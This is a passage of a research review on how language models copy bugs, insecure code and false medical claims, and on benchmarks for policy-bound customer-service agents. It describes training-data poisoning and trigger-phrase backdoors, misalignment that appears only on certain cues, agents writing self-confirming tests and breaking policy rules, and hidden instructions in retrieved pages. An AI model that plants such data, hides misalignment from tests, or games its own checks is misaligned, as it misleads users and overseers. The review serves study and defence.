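*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction on Codex, a family of models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on Python files from GitHub. It also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt at each.

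For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, the kind that often produces a wrong answer without an error message. One solution is meant to list the planets whose orbits lie between those of two others. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns an empty list for Earth and Mercury, because it assumes that the first planet is closer to the Sun.

Each prompt contained three solved problems, either all correct or all buggy, followed by a new problem. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. A comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

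Unfamiliar prompts can confuse a model, which would produce a similar result. Chen and colleagues think this was a minor factor because GitHub contains plenty of code with bugs like these. The gap's growth with model size also fits the idea that the model infers the quality of the document. A model can treat the two prompts differently only if it can distinguish buggy code from correct code, and larger models are presumably better at this.

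### Finishing a function that already has a bug

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the function the model had to finish, whereas the Codex experiment put bugs in separate functions. They built 1,896 tasks by taking the beginnings of correct HumanEval solutions and replacing one operator in each with its opposite. One function, for example, checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, and the altered version subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. For more realistic bugs, they used the first half of programs that people had submitted to coding contests, pairing each rejected program with an accepted one by the same person.

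The table shows how often a single completion passed all the tests. In the contest tasks, "no beginning" means the model received only the problem and the lines that read the input.

| Model and tasks | Correct beginning | No beginning | Beginning with a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, changed operators | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| InCoder-6B, changed operators | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |
| CodeGen-2B, contest entries | 37.8% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
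| InCoder-6B, contest entries | 32.3% | 6.4% | 1.8% |

The models did worse with buggy starting code than with none. Part of the reason is that they had to build on the lines they received, and some of those lines are hard to turn into a correct program.

The model's tendency to match the quality of its prompt probably explains little of this drop. The researchers inspected CodeGen-2B's failures and found that in 90% of the tasks the model had written its usual continuation, as if the bug weren't there. Those continuations would often have been correct if the code before them had no bug. Codex, by contrast, seems to have responded to bugs in the prompt by writing worse code.

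To repair the beginning, the researchers looked for the line containing the token that differed most from the model's predictions and had another model rewrite it. This raised CodeGen-2B's score on the changed-operator tasks from 3.1% to 24.9%. But when the beginning was already correct, the same procedure lowered the score from 54.9% to 49.6%, because it sometimes rewrote good lines. On the contest entries, discarding the beginning worked better than repairing it. All these models are small by current standards.

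### Old bugs that models write again

Models can also reproduce bugs when the prompt contains no obvious mistake. Guo, Ye and colleagues (*LLMs are Bug Replicators*, 2025) took 546 bugs that developers of Java projects had since fixed. They gave each model the code up to the faulty line and asked it to continue. GPT-4o wrote the corrected line exactly in 27.7% of cases and the original buggy line exactly in 27.8%. The researchers see the exact matches as a sign that the model had memorised the old code. But most programmers might write the same bug there, so a model could produce it without having seen that code.

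In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by checking what was in the models' training data. They took 16,899 buggy lines, also from Java projects, each paired with its fix, and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a public code collection used to train the models they tested. Neither version appeared for 67% of the pairs, only the fix appeared for 14%, and only the bug appeared for 7%. They then compared how well StarCoder2-7B, an open model, predicted each version, averaging over the line's tokens.

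| Versions in the training set | Pairs in which the model predicted the fix better |
|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% |
| Neither | 57% |
| Both | 51% |
| Only the bug | 44% |

The training set therefore influenced the model's preference, but only moderately. When the models wrote the line themselves, they produced the bug more often than the fix in every group, even for pairs where the training set contained neither. Memorisation can't easily explain the result for those pairs. All the pairs come from real mistakes by programmers, so the buggy line is often more natural to write, much as "own" was a more natural word than "owl". The fixes also tend to be longer, and a model has to get more tokens right to reproduce a longer line exactly.

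The researchers suggest that the models "know" the fix even when they write the bug. Their evidence is that the least probable token in the fixed line usually has a higher probability than the least probable token in the buggy one. But with StarCoder2-7B, the fix scored higher on this measure in 78% of pairs when only the bug was in the training set, and in 68% when only the fix was. If the measure captured what the model had learned about correct code, one would expect the second figure to be higher.

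### Security flaws in current agents' code

Many security flaws are edge cases too. The program works for ordinary users but does something harmful when an attacker sends an unusual input, such as a file name that leads outside the intended folder. Tests of ordinary behaviour miss these flaws. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a research review, reports that attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed the functional tests in BaxBench, a set of web-server tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six leading coding agents on 450 tasks and found that their code usually worked but was rarely secure.

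Such rates depend heavily on how researchers look for flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which an automatic scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the code found it in 74%. Running real attacks on the code avoids false alarms but reveals only the flaws that someone wrote an attack for.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest current counterpart to the Codex experiment. The researchers gave agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in the security of the existing code. They built 20 pairs from five real C and C++ projects. In each pair, they removed the code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. In one version, similar code elsewhere in the project included the protective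 check, such as making sure that data fits in the space reserved for it, and in the other version it didn't. The instructions didn't mention security, and each agent tried every task five times.

All five models wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The average gap was 35 percentage points, and the smallest was 25. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91% of its attempts secure without the insecure code and 42% with it. The problem isn't confined to older systems, since the models tested included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. An attempt at these tasks counted as secure if the project compiled and a known attack failed, so some of the "secure" code may not have worked as intended. That makes the absolute rates uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain such large gaps between identical tasks.

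The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In another 96 tasks, they wrote a new web application alongside finished, unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The drop for Claude Opus 5 was 2.1 points, or about six programs out of 288, which could be chance. But the share fell for all three models tested, and it fell further when the prompt included an instruction to follow the existing style.

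The study also found that insecure neighbouring code made little difference when its flaws were of a type that couldn't occur in the new program. The agents therefore seem to have used particular pieces of code as templates. If they had been inferring that the project's authors were careless in general, any flaw should have made their code worse. The Codex experiment fits a general inference about quality better, because the buggy examples made Codex's code worse even though they solved unrelated problems. Current agents may differ from Codex because they have had far more post-training, but nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

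Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code had mixed effects. With the warning, Opus 5 did as well beside insecure web applications as it had with no neighbouring applications, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than without the warning. The agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring applications when given the warning than when told to follow the existing style, so they appear to have relied less on all the existing code rather than avoiding only the bad parts.

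Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written for the C and C++ tasks. The agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average, so a separate review step could catch many of these flaws, although bugs are easier to find when you have been asked to look for them. When asked instead to explain their choice, the agents said in 77% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project. The controlled comparison supports this explanation, although agents' explanations of their own behaviour aren't always accurate.

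### Training on tests that miss the edge case

Developers can reward a model during post-training for writing programs that pass tests. This should weaken its tendency to match bad code in the prompt, because a correct program earns the reward even when the surrounding code is bad. But two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, whatever their other differences.

In a common form of this training, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the result is

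new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Two programs with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes `days < 30` half of the time and `days <= 30` 30% of the time, and that its other programs fail even ordinary tests. If the penalty is weak enough for training to remove nearly all the failing programs, the probabilities change roughly as follows.

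| Program | Before training | Trained without a test for day 30 | Trained with a test for day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `days < 30` | 50% | 62.5% | 0% |
| `days <= 30` | 30% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Fails ordinary tests | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Without a test for day 30, training raises the pass rate from 80% to 100%, but the share of programs that handle day 30 correctly rises only from 30% to 37.5%. At a low temperature, the model would write the wrong version every time, before and after training. In practice, a model trained on many tasks might learn to check boundaries in general if enough of the other tests covered them.

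Security results are consistent with this account, since ordinary tests rarely include an attack. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing code that worked, but that the code's security hadn't improved as much. The paper concludes that current post-training for reasoning improves function but isn't sufficient for security. However, it compares finished models, which may differ in much more than the tests used in training.

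Even carefully written tests miss edge cases. HumanEval+ is a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) reports that 21 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions fail these tests. Sixteen fail because of boundary conditions, slow performance or the structure of the input, and five because the problem is ambiguous. A model rewarded for passing the original tests could have received full reward for code with the same mistakes.

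Larger projects have the same problem. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two other models by replacing 212 changes that people had made to open-source projects with the models' versions. Researchers ran the projects' own tests and then compared the code by hand. A high pass rate on the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

Coding agents often write their own tests, but these can repeat the error they should catch. A model that interprets "within 30 days" as excluding day 30 may write a test that expects `can_return(30)` to be false, and its faulty function will pass. *DualGauge* (2025) describes agents that submitted their programs once their own tests passed, without checking them against the requirements. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found that some tests written by models checked nothing meaningful and others expected the wrong answer. Coverage,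 a common measure of how thorough tests are, records only which lines of a program the tests ran, so it doesn't reveal a wrong expectation. A single test of `can_return`, for any day, gives 100% coverage.

### Insecure code and behaviour outside programming

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This differs from copying a flaw in the prompt because the training changes the model's weights, and the later prompt need not contain any code.

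The mixture formula suggests an explanation. Someone who gives people vulnerable code without warning them may be careless or malicious in other ways too. If fine-tuning gives more weight to such authors, it should also change the model's answers on other subjects. This would fit the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects among characters the model has already learned to imitate.

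Training on good examples may not reliably cure the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, as well as misaligned models later trained on such examples. To measure behaviour outside programming, the researchers excluded answers that were mostly Python code. They conclude that common remedies can hide the misalignment so that it appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. A model could then pass a safety test made up of ordinary questions and still misbehave when a user's request resembled its insecure training data.

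## False medical statements in the training text

A statement about a vaccine cannot be tested quickly, as a program can, and a patient who believes a false one may be harmed. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 by Alber and colleagues at New York University, investigates how little false text it takes to change a model's medical answers. Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful text into training data.

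### One false token in 100,000

The team worked with the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for training. According to TechSpot, they picked 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles and trained models on the result. These models made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on medical subjects the team had not targeted. Training on insecure code similarly affects a model's behaviour outside programming, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

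The team then lowered the share of false text. For vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper, as quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*.

That sentence doesn't include the starting rate, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time, a relative increase of 4.8% would bring the rate to about 10.5%, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would bring it to 14.8%. TechSpot also reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this share of false text, but that figure is a total rate rather than an increase, so it can't show which kind of increase the 4.8% is.

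The evidence for harm at the lowest share is also fairly weak. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038. If the false text had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. He also notes that the team used only one training collection. The headline of Tangermann's article describes the whole model as "compromised", which goes well beyond this evidence.

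The figure of 0.001% also understates how common the false text was among text about vaccines, because most of the training text had nothing to do with them. On average, each of the 60 topics appeared in roughly 0.075% of the Pile's documents. If vaccines were a typical topic and those documents were of typical length, 100 billion tokens would include about 75 million from documents that mention vaccines. One million false tokens would then be 1.3% of that text, over a thousand times their share of all the training text. Many documents that mention a vaccine don't discuss its safety, so the false articles probably made up an even larger share of those that do.

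### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The altered models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team used. An average score can hide the damage, as it can with rare exceptions. If five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concern vaccines, getting them all wrong lowers the score by half a percentage point, which is well within the margin of error of about three points either way on a score of 60%. Multiple-choice exams can also miss a false claim that the model would make in conversation, because the claim may not be among the options.

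Harmful training examples can severely damage a model's medical advice while barely lowering its exam scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) compared two versions of GPT-4o, one fine-tuned on sound examples and one on harmful examples. The version trained on sound examples recommended vaccines in 99.5% of cases, and the other did so in 20.4%. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, they scored 81.9 and 78.9 respectively.

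A model's benchmark score can also fall when the text it is trained on is true. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters on a false fact about the spleen, and its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell by 8 points. A copy trained in the same way on the true version lost only 0.2 points less. With false capital cities, the score fell by 4.4 points, 0.3 more than with true ones. Further training itself caused most of the decline, as it did for the model trained on clean web pages.

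### Asking about the fact directly

Another option is to ask the model about the false claim itself, but the answers can mislead in both directions. In their main experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each altered fact. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

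The researchers then tested whether models used the same knowledge in a decision. A model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was one of four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on the truth. Part of this contrast comes from the design, since the program can correct one wrong answer in seven. But the smallest model was inconsistent even on single questions. When a question separated the true capital from the false one, this model favoured the false one 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

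A model could also answer a direct question correctly and still make wrong decisions that depended on the same fact. With 500 false statements per fact, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 decisions that had switched from the true capital to the false one in the first model, and 12 of 18 in the second. Two clean models differed in this way on only about 3 and 1.5 decisions. Later training on the truth restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it.

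Results about capitals from a game with eight cities may not apply to medicine. Still, a model that correctly denies that a vaccine causes a disease might give worse advice about who should have the vaccine, so a safety test should check both the fact and the advice.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also tried to catch false statements after the model had written them. Their program finds medical terms in an answer and compares the phrases containing them with a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores vetted facts, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", as links between terms. The program works without access to the model's weights, and NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that it runs on consumer hardware in nearly real time.

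In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the harmful content. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that 81.3% of the flags were correct (the precision) and that the F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 85.7%. The figures are slightly inconsistent, because an F1 score of 85.7% implies a precision of about 80%. With either precision, roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

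A much larger share of the program's flags would be false alarms in a setting where harmful statements are rare. If half of the passages in the simulation were harmful, a precision of 80% implies that the program flagged about 23% of the sound passages. The table applies the same rates to a system in which only 1% of passages are harmful.

| Harmful passages in 1,000 | Harmful ones flagged | Sound ones flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
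|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 460 | 115 | 80% |
| 10 | 9 | 228 | 4% |

The 50% figure is invented, so the last row is only an illustration. But a doctor who saw 228 false alarms for every nine real ones would soon ignore every alarm.

A graph of simple links would also have trouble with exceptions. "Aspirin reduces fever" is true, but doctors advise against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox because it can cause a rare but dangerous reaction. A program that found the link between aspirin and fever could approve a text that recommends aspirin for a child with flu, unless the graph contained the exception and the program looked for it.

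The alternatives did worse. TechSpot reports that neither changing the prompt nor instruction tuning undid the effect of the false articles.

### Share or count

An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged the assumption that harm depends on the share of false text, which would make larger training sets harder to corrupt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to make a model write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt.

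The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Training on over 20 times as much clean text gave the larger models no extra protection. Success also depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, when the researchers fine-tuned already trained models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

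This doesn't carry over directly to false beliefs, which ordinary documents can contradict. No ordinary document contains the invented trigger phrase, so every document that does contain it continues with gibberish, however much other text there is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

True statements about vaccines, by contrast, are numerous, and a larger training set contains more of them. If, as assumed earlier, a model gives each answer in proportion to the text supporting it, 2,000 false statements and 18,000 true ones give the false answer a probability of 10%. If a training set 20 times larger contains 360,000 true statements but still only 2,000 false ones, the probability falls to 0.6%.

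Alber and colleagues extrapolated by assuming that the false articles' share of the training text matters, rather than their number. TechSpot quotes them as saying that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, 20 times as many for 20 times as much text. If only the number mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. No experiment has tested which assumption is right for medical claims. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of how models acquire false beliefs in further training, varies the ratio of false to true statements about each fact, which seems the better measure. By that measure, a rare disease or a new drug is more exposed than a common vaccine, because there are few true pages about it to offset the false ones.

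The fixed count has two other limits. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another triggered behaviour, in which the model switched from English to German. Anthropic also says in its account of the work that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### Outdated advice and popular myths

Models can learn false medical claims even if nobody plants them in the training text. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched public training collections for 12 disputed or debunked associations, such as the one between vaccines and autism. They found that a "non-negligible portion" of documents supported such claims, and that models could repeat them. They asked models about each association in two ways, "Is there any evidence that X causes Y?" and "How does X cause Y?", because the second assumes the claim is true.

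Unlike a planted error, a popular myth reaches the model because many sites repeat it in much the same form, so it doesn't cancel out as random noise does. Another result by Krestnikov suggests that errors needn't be uniform to avoid cancelling out. In one set of tests, he drew the errors from several false rules. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, the truth lost its small advantage once the model could learn to predict which false rule would come next. A myth found mainly on one kind of health site would be predictable in the same way, though he didn't test medical text.

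Outdated advice is harder to remove because it comes from respectable sources. In 2000, American paediatricians recommended keeping peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until the age of three. Since 2017, American guidelines have recommended giving peanuts to most of these infants in their first year. A quality filter would probably keep an article with the old advice. PubMed, the main index of medical research, also includes papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

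A model trained on real misinformation can also repeat the general claim without its details. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 256,000 tokens that included 100 passages from such posts, then asked it for summaries and briefings about the fires. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. It often did so without the inflated number, so a checker that looked only for "183 arsonists" would miss those answers.

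False text does not cause all of the models' medical errors. Jia and colleagues also tested models on abbreviations from hospital notes and found that they tended to know the ones that were common in their training text. "AVSS", for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in an estimated 12 documents in Dolma, a training collection of 2.3 trillion tokens. LLaMA models expanded 54% of 100 abbreviations correctly with 7 billion parameters and 71% with 65 billion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, expanded 96% correctly.

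### Whether finished models repeat what they read

A February 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* put false advice in prompts rather than in training text. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge notes, collected health myths from Reddit, and wrote 300 short clinical cases. Several models accepted an altered note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai reports nine models and over a million prompts, while The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

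Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems* reports that models accepted the false information in about 32% of cases overall, almost 47% for discharge notes and 9% for Reddit myths. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models favour formal text, but the claims differed as well as the style. The models may have recognised the Reddit myths, because many web pages debunk popular myths and none debunk a recommendation that a researcher has just made up. A fairer test would put the same claim into both kinds of text.

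These rates measure how readily a model accepts what it is given, not how much misinformation it learned in training or how readily it writes falsehoods on request. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (2026) found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every such request, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses.

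Many medical systems use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. This can supply the current peanut guideline to a model that learned the old one. If models accept clinical text as readily as the results with discharge notes suggest, they are likely to follow a vetted guideline, but also an outdated one that nobody removed from the collection. There is little evidence on how much vetted retrieval helps, and in the New York experiment such retrieval reportedly did little to counteract the false articles.

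*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a 2026 review, recommends checking where retrieved text comes from and comparing answers with medical knowledge bases. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or clinical note that the system retrieves, and considers this a more pressing risk for such systems than poisoned training data. Even when the collection is trustworthy and current, a search can miss an exception. For example, a search for "fever in children" might return the page on doses but not the one on aspirin and flu.

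## Customer-service agents bound by a written policy

A chatbot can give a customer the wrong rule even when its answer links to the right one. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people who travel because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out claims after the trip.

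Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for a refund within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It said that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

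Nobody established why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, so it may have been a language model that left out a clause or a simple program that repeated an outdated script. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the case among recent AI failures and classes it mainly as the failure of a technical component, which the evidence doesn't establish. The case shows that a company can be held liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about a policy, but it doesn't show how often language models give such answers.

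### A simulated customer and a real database check

Many companies now want a model to issue refunds as well as describe the refund rules. A model that does this is an agent, and its mistakes change bookings and bank balances. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, a test for such agents, at Sierra, a company that sells them. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

A second language model plays the customer. It gets a description, hidden from the agent, of who the customer is and what they want, and it reveals these details gradually. The agent has the company's policy in its prompt and about a dozen tools for looking up and changing records in a database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the only correct final state and whether the agent's messages included any figures the customer needed.

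In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. Her hidden instructions are to choose whichever saves more money if she can't do both, and to ask for both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64.

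This check does not require judging the wording of a conversation, but it misses some violations. An agent that returned the bottle without first asking Mei Davis to confirm would break the policy and still pass.

### The chance of eight successes in a row

Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose agent A has a 90% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

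| | One run | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| Agent B | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Programmers often use a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. It reverses the ranking of A and B, since A would almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts at any task, while B would still fail on 10% of tasks. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep the attempt that works. A customer gets only one attempt, and an airline has to handle the same request correctly for thousands of customers.

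To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k)/C(n, k). If eight of ten runs succeed, 28 of the 45 pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

A high pass^8 doesn't make B safe, since the tasks B always fails may be the ones that involve the policy's exceptions. But B's failures are easier to manage, because the company can find those tasks by testing and give them to a person.

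### The first results, from 2024

GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested. It completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single run. On the shop tasks, its pass^8, the average chance of completing the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. It would have been 2% if GPT-4o had the same 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always succeeded or always failed on each task. GPT-4o therefore succeeded consistently on some tasks but only some of the time on many others.

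The researchers examined one run of every shop task and found 36 failures that were the agent's fault. In just over half, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong or gave the customer wrong information. A quarter came from misunderstanding the rules. For example, GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second, because the policy allows only one exchange per order. It should have first listed all the items to be exchanged. In most of the remaining failures, the agent completed only part of a request that had several parts.

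They also removed the policy from the prompt. GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, which suggests it had mostly relied on common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, its score fell from 33% to 11%. GPT-3.5's score on the airline tasks barely changed, falling from 10.8% to 9.6%, so it had apparently made little use of the policy. A good score on rules that match common sense is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow rules that common sense wouldn't suggest.

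The airline scores are less reliable than the shop scores. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous instructions. An agent that followed the policy correctly could fail some of these tasks.

### Newer versions of the test

τ²-bench, released in 2025, adds 114 tasks in telecoms. As *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, both the agent and the customer can use tools in these tasks, as they might on a technical support call. The errors in the airline answers carried over. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports using a corrected set from the testing of Claude Opus 4.5, along with extra instructions to stop the simulated customer from ending conversations wrongly. Scores from different developers are comparable only if they made the same corrections.

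*Divergent Paths* (October 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated runs. It ran three models 50 times on each of 200 τ²-bench tasks. Each model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on roughly half of the tasks: 123 for GPT-5-mini, 111 for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, and 94 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These counts include any task with at least one failure and one success, so the models may have nearly always completed many of them. The researchers also chose the 200 tasks from a set of 278 based on earlier runs with Qwen, so the shares could be different in the full set.

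*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a newer set of banking tasks in which the policy is not in the prompt, so the agent has to find the relevant rules in a collection of guides, FAQ pages and compliance procedures. According to *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), the best models in published results complete about 25% of these tasks in a single run. Putting the right documents in the prompt raises the best scores to only about 40%. Search is therefore part of the problem, but even the best models fail most of the tasks when the rules are in the prompt.

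*MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simulated phone calls in September. Its 490 scenarios cover 49 agents, whose instructions are typically about 31,000 characters long. Six of the seven models earned between 82% and 89% of the available points for choosing the right tool. They differed much more in achieving what the caller had asked for, where they ranged from 42% to 73%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, 73.9 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 scored 53.9.

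Most of the gap came from wrong details, actions in the wrong order, broken rules and errors in what the agent told the caller. GPT-4o failed in a similar way in 2024, usually choosing the right kind of action but getting a detail wrong. The ranking is less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, which may have favoured it, and nobody has compared the two automatic judges with human graders. The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever they could, so the scores probably understate what the models can do. They ran each scenario only once, so the scores don't measure consistency.

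### Four parts of reliability

The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, which first appeared in February 2026, covers 15 models in its revised version, counting GPT-5.2 at two settings:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (two settings) and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

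The researchers tested them on the 26 airline tasks that the audit had found to be sound, and on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files.

For consistency, an agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task receives a score of

(2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest when p is a half. Dividing the variance by that maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, as does one that always fails, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the earlier example, agent A scores 0.64 and agent B scores 1.

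The study used only five runs per task, and so few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a true success rate of 50% would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and agent A would score about 0.71. This has little effect on comparisons between models, since all had five runs, but it makes the absolute scores slightly too high.

Robustness is the share of an agent's normal accuracy that remains when conditions change. To test this, the researchers reworded instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. An agent that claims 90% confidence on a task loses 0.81 points if it fails and 0.01 if it succeeds.

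The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule, such as one requiring it to check a customer's identity, with how serious the violations are. If 2% of runs include a violation and the average severity is 0.5, the score is 0.99. The score could be this high even if one of the violations exposed a customer's personal data, so the researchers report safety separately and leave it out of their overall reliability score.

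Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy, moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. No model was highly consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Models' confidence matched their accuracy noticeably better than before, and recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

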